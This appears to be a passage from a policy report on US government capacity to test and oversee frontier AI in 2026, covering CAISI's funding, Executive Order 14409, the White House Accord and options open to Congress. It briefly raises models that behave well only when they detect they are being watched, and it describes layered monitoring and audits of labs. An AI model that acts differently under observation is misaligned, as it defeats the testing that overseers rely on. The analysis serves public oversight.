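Some observers saw the beginnings of state control in the dispute. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) call the threat to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute thought that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies how far the government would go to get its way. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the threat extortion and warned that it could destroy bipartisan support for the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The dispute also resembled what Alex Karp had predicted would happen to companies that snub the military. It was not nationalization in the strict sense, because the state took no shares, model weights or board seats.

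Others saw a customer rejecting a supplier's terms, and held that the Pentagon need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with military operations. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) draws this view from the September ruling. Even Lin agreed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

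This describes the dispute well up to February 24. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the department could then have ended the contract through ordinary procurement channels, but chose a rarely used law instead. The department threatened to commandeer Anthropic and to forbid other companies to trade with it, which a customer who is only changing suppliers would not do.

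The dispute did not test the hardest part of nationalization, though, which is legally forcing a lab to comply. Rozenshtein noted in February that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat of an order under the Defense Production Act was enough to change Anthropic's behavior. The threat did not change it, and the department never issued the order. No court has therefore decided whether the act can force a lab to remove a limit from a contract, let alone from a model.

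## Whether government agencies could do the job

The US government could probably become good at testing frontier models within a year or two, if Congress paid for it and the president let the testers publish what they found. Neither had happened by early December 2026. There is much less reason to think any agency could run an AGI project.

### CAISI's money and people

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Over the next twelve months, Anthropic has committed to spend an average of more than $10 million on computing every 75 minutes.

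CAISI does a lot with this money. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a criminal who got past the safeguards could do. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment.

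CAISI's troubles in 2026 were political as well as financial. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Its officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name since 2023.

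Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, and outsiders will struggle to judge as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

Pay is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that skilled evaluators could easily earn more at a company. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty". That could work, since some people will take a large pay cut for two years but not for a career. But if an evaluator on a two-year tour waits eight months for a security clearance, she has 16 months left for classified work. She may also hope to work next for one of the companies she is testing. And after what happened to Burns, a candidate from a lab has to wonder whether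 a former employer could get her fired.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. They supply the models, employ most of the people who understand them, and own much of the country's computing power. The private sector owns almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Slow government purchasing adds to the problem. If CAISI needed nine months to sign a contract for more computing power, a lab could release several models in the meantime.

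### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That gives it nearly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on higher pay or more computing power. The Associated Press says the British budget is about eight times as large as CAISI's, probably because it leaves out CAISI's loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

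The British institute is also closer to the people who make decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies did not mention, but the British institute has the stronger public record.

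Britain's AI Security Institute is good evidence that a state can hire technical staff at a price the United States could easily afford. But the institute has no direct regulatory powers, and it tests models that other people build. An agency that is good at finding flaws in models may not be able to manage their training.

By a rough estimate, American testing might need 40 to 90 people. Suppose five labs each release six models a year, and a team of eight spends 30 days on each. On average, two or three reviews would be going on at once. Releases tend to bunch, so CAISI might want five teams, or 40 people. At $300,000 per person, including overhead, they would cost $12 million a year. Placing ten more evaluators inside each lab would add $15 million. Computing power would cost extra, but the $27 million payroll would be only about a third of the British institute's budget.

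### Three capacities the government needs

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, starts from the problem that AI changes faster than officials can gather evidence about it. Egan and colleagues recommend that the government build three capacities instead of waiting for proof or regulating on speculation. These are situational awareness (detecting and understanding new capabilities and risks), policy agility (changing the rules quickly when those risks materialize), and incident response (containing the damage when something goes wrong).

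They argue that this would help the industry too, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades. The table compares some of their recommendations with what the government had done a year later.

| Capacity | What they recommended | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, fund it properly and prepare for compulsory testing | CAISI has the same appropriation, the National Security Agency decides which models need special review, and testing is voluntary |
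| Policy agility | Create a standing group of agencies, write contingency plans and report regularly to Congress | A task force exists, but it reports to the president and his chief of staff |
| Incident response | Hold drills with companies and review each incident afterward | The task force is studying how labs should report incidents |

The government acted quickly in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but its experts had little to do with the decision. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that CAISI's results affected what happened. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic came the following Monday. Making CAISI the lead agency might have fixed this, but more money for testing would not have, because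 the people making the decision did not have to consult the testers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government acted against Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, which Mondaq describes in detail. The hypothetical Larkfield could submit a new model to the government. Officials would measure its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". If it was, Larkfield would give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies, which officials would help choose. The order states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

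The NSA is a sensible choice in some ways, because it already has staff with security clearances who understand hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to keep some of the flaws a model finds for its own use. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would fall below the threshold, as would one that was dangerous mainly because it sped up AI research.

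Some secrecy is reasonable, because a lab could train its model to do well on a published test. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the general standard, so that Larkfield would know before training whether its model was likely to qualify.

The order was a compromise between security officials and opponents of regulation. Security officials had been alarmed since April, when Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump abandoned a later draft in May that gave the government 90 days. The version he signed cut this to 30 days and kept the review voluntary.

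The opponents of regulation won the argument over the text, but security officials soon got much of what they wanted by other means. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could use its say over partners against companies it was in conflict with. His fear is reasonable, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

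The shorter window benefits the labs. With $15 billion of yearly sales at stake, Larkfield would lose about $1.2 billion from a 30-day delay, compared with nearly $3.7 billion from a 90-day one. Thirty days is probably enough to run a standard set of hacking tests, but not to find out whether a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched.

### The framework that nobody published

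The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the review, and a White House official said they finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On August 4, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to discuss the framework, which several of them had not seen beforehand. Semafor reports that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, and that the White House would share those details only with companies that attended.

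There appears to be no public list of the companies that have joined the framework or the models the government has tested under it. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. CAISI has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but these predate the framework.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. If she is right, the arrangement has the disadvantages of both voluntary and compulsory testing. A company under pressure cannot cite a published standard or make a formal appeal, and the public cannot be sure that every dangerous model is reviewed. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria.

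The framework also exempts open-weight models for now. This is a large gap because Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, comes close to the top American models in some areas, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. CAISI can download and test such models without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but only after they have been released to everyone.

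Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. His proposal was partly a response to companies' complaints about improvised reviews. Such a body could charge the labs fees and pay its staff far more than a federal agency can, which would make hiring easier. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If five labs paid equal fees, an AI regulator would get a fifth of its income from each. The government would have to set the fees and make them compulsory so that no lab could punish the regulator by withholding money.

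### The White House Accord

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all three.

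Unlike the June order, the accord covers training as well as release, and biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. But it creates no legal duty. If Larkfield's auditor found that the company's controls had failed, it would report to the board rather than to an official who could intervene. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

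The accord might still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If Larkfield had no auditor and its model caused a blackout, the victims could argue in court that a careful lab would have hired one.

On December 3, administration officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the auditor's quality is much harder. METR, with about 30 people,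 spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic alone. Six companies looking for auditors at once may find that skilled evaluators are scarce outside the government too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. Its three vice chairs, according to the charter reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

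The charter covers threats to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, water and biosecurity. It also proposes examining whether the law should require labs to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Examining that question could be the task force's most useful work, given that the Australian Medicare intrusion went unreported for months.

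The White House has released few details of the group's powers. The group reportedly coordinates agencies and makes recommendations, and nothing suggests that it can order a lab to do anything. It is also supposed to consider how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

All four leaders have law degrees, according to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, and none has worked as an AI researcher. This need not be a problem if they listen to people who have. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to its risk management as a model. Kupor may be the most important member for CAISI, because his office can help agencies hire specialists faster and sometimes pay them more.

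However, one drawback of putting an intelligence chief in charge is secrecy, which makes it harder for outside experts to point out mistakes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. But the group formally adopted its charter only in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and counting from then would make the report due about 11 days later. The task force had apparently published no findings by early December. The dates set for the accord are its most concrete public result so far.

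### What Congress can do

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a 56-44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans there.

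A veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Trump has resisted new safety rules, so a bill giving an agency the power to block dangerous models, as Amodei wants, would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

Strengthening CAISI is much less divisive. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount even though the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

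Two senators from each party have proposed a similar law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also make it easier for agencies to hire technical experts (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). Kratsios supports writing CAISI into law, but in January he wanted it to concentrate on technical standards (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). The administration might therefore accept a permanent CAISI but resist one that polices the labs. If a bill has not become law when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

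Even a successful bill may not provide any money. Authorizing $20 million only permits Congress to spend it, and a separate spending law has to supply the funds. If Congress passed the authorization without the extra funding, CAISI would have a secure legal status, but its funding would stay at $10 million.

Congress could attach AI provisions to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as a spending bill or the yearly defense bill. The president cannot veto individual provisions, so he would have to accept the AI provisions or reject the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left legal protections for internet companies in place, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Supporters of stricter chip export controls are trying to add them to this year's defense bill. This method suits narrow measures with support in both parties, such as funding for CAISI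 or a requirement to report incidents. A full licensing system would be more likely to make the whole bill fail.

Congress can also investigate without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey said his party planned to issue many subpoenas. From January, a committee could demand the text of the August framework and a list of the models tested under it. The White House could resist, especially over classified parts.

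Democrats have not agreed on who would lead such an investigation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Without a panel, several committees might question the same officials while none examined the whole problem.

### What money or law could fix quickly

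Trump could remove some of the obstacles in a day, without new money or a new law. He could let CAISI publish again, put one official in charge of decisions about dangerous models, and require that official to read CAISI's results before acting.

Congress could solve the budget problem in its next spending bill. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million would cost far less than most national security purchases. A law could also require pre-release testing and give evaluators access to unreleased models, though negotiating it would probably take months even with Trump's support.

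Hiring would take longer. Few people have tested frontier models, and the labs, the British institute and the new auditors all want to hire them. CAISI could train good programmers and scientists who lack this experience, but that would take time. Security clearances would add further delay. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its facility clearance. If CAISI kept much of its testing unclassified, new staff could start work before their clearances came through.

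Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the final result. If an agent books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, testers will miss the mistake unless they examine every step. An agent may take thousands of steps, which people are slow to check, and testers who use another AI to check them must then check that AI too.

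Funding cannot guarantee CAISI's independence. Congress could give its director a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a president might still be able to fire a director who published unwelcome results. Good candidates will watch how the White House treats the next director.

Running a government-led project would be harder than any of this. Aschenbrenner's version would bring in the labs' own researchers, so the government would not have to hire thousands. But the officials in charge would still have to judge what those researchers told them and decide whether to stop a training run that might determine the outcome of a war. In June, the officials deciding about a single model made little use of the experts they already had.
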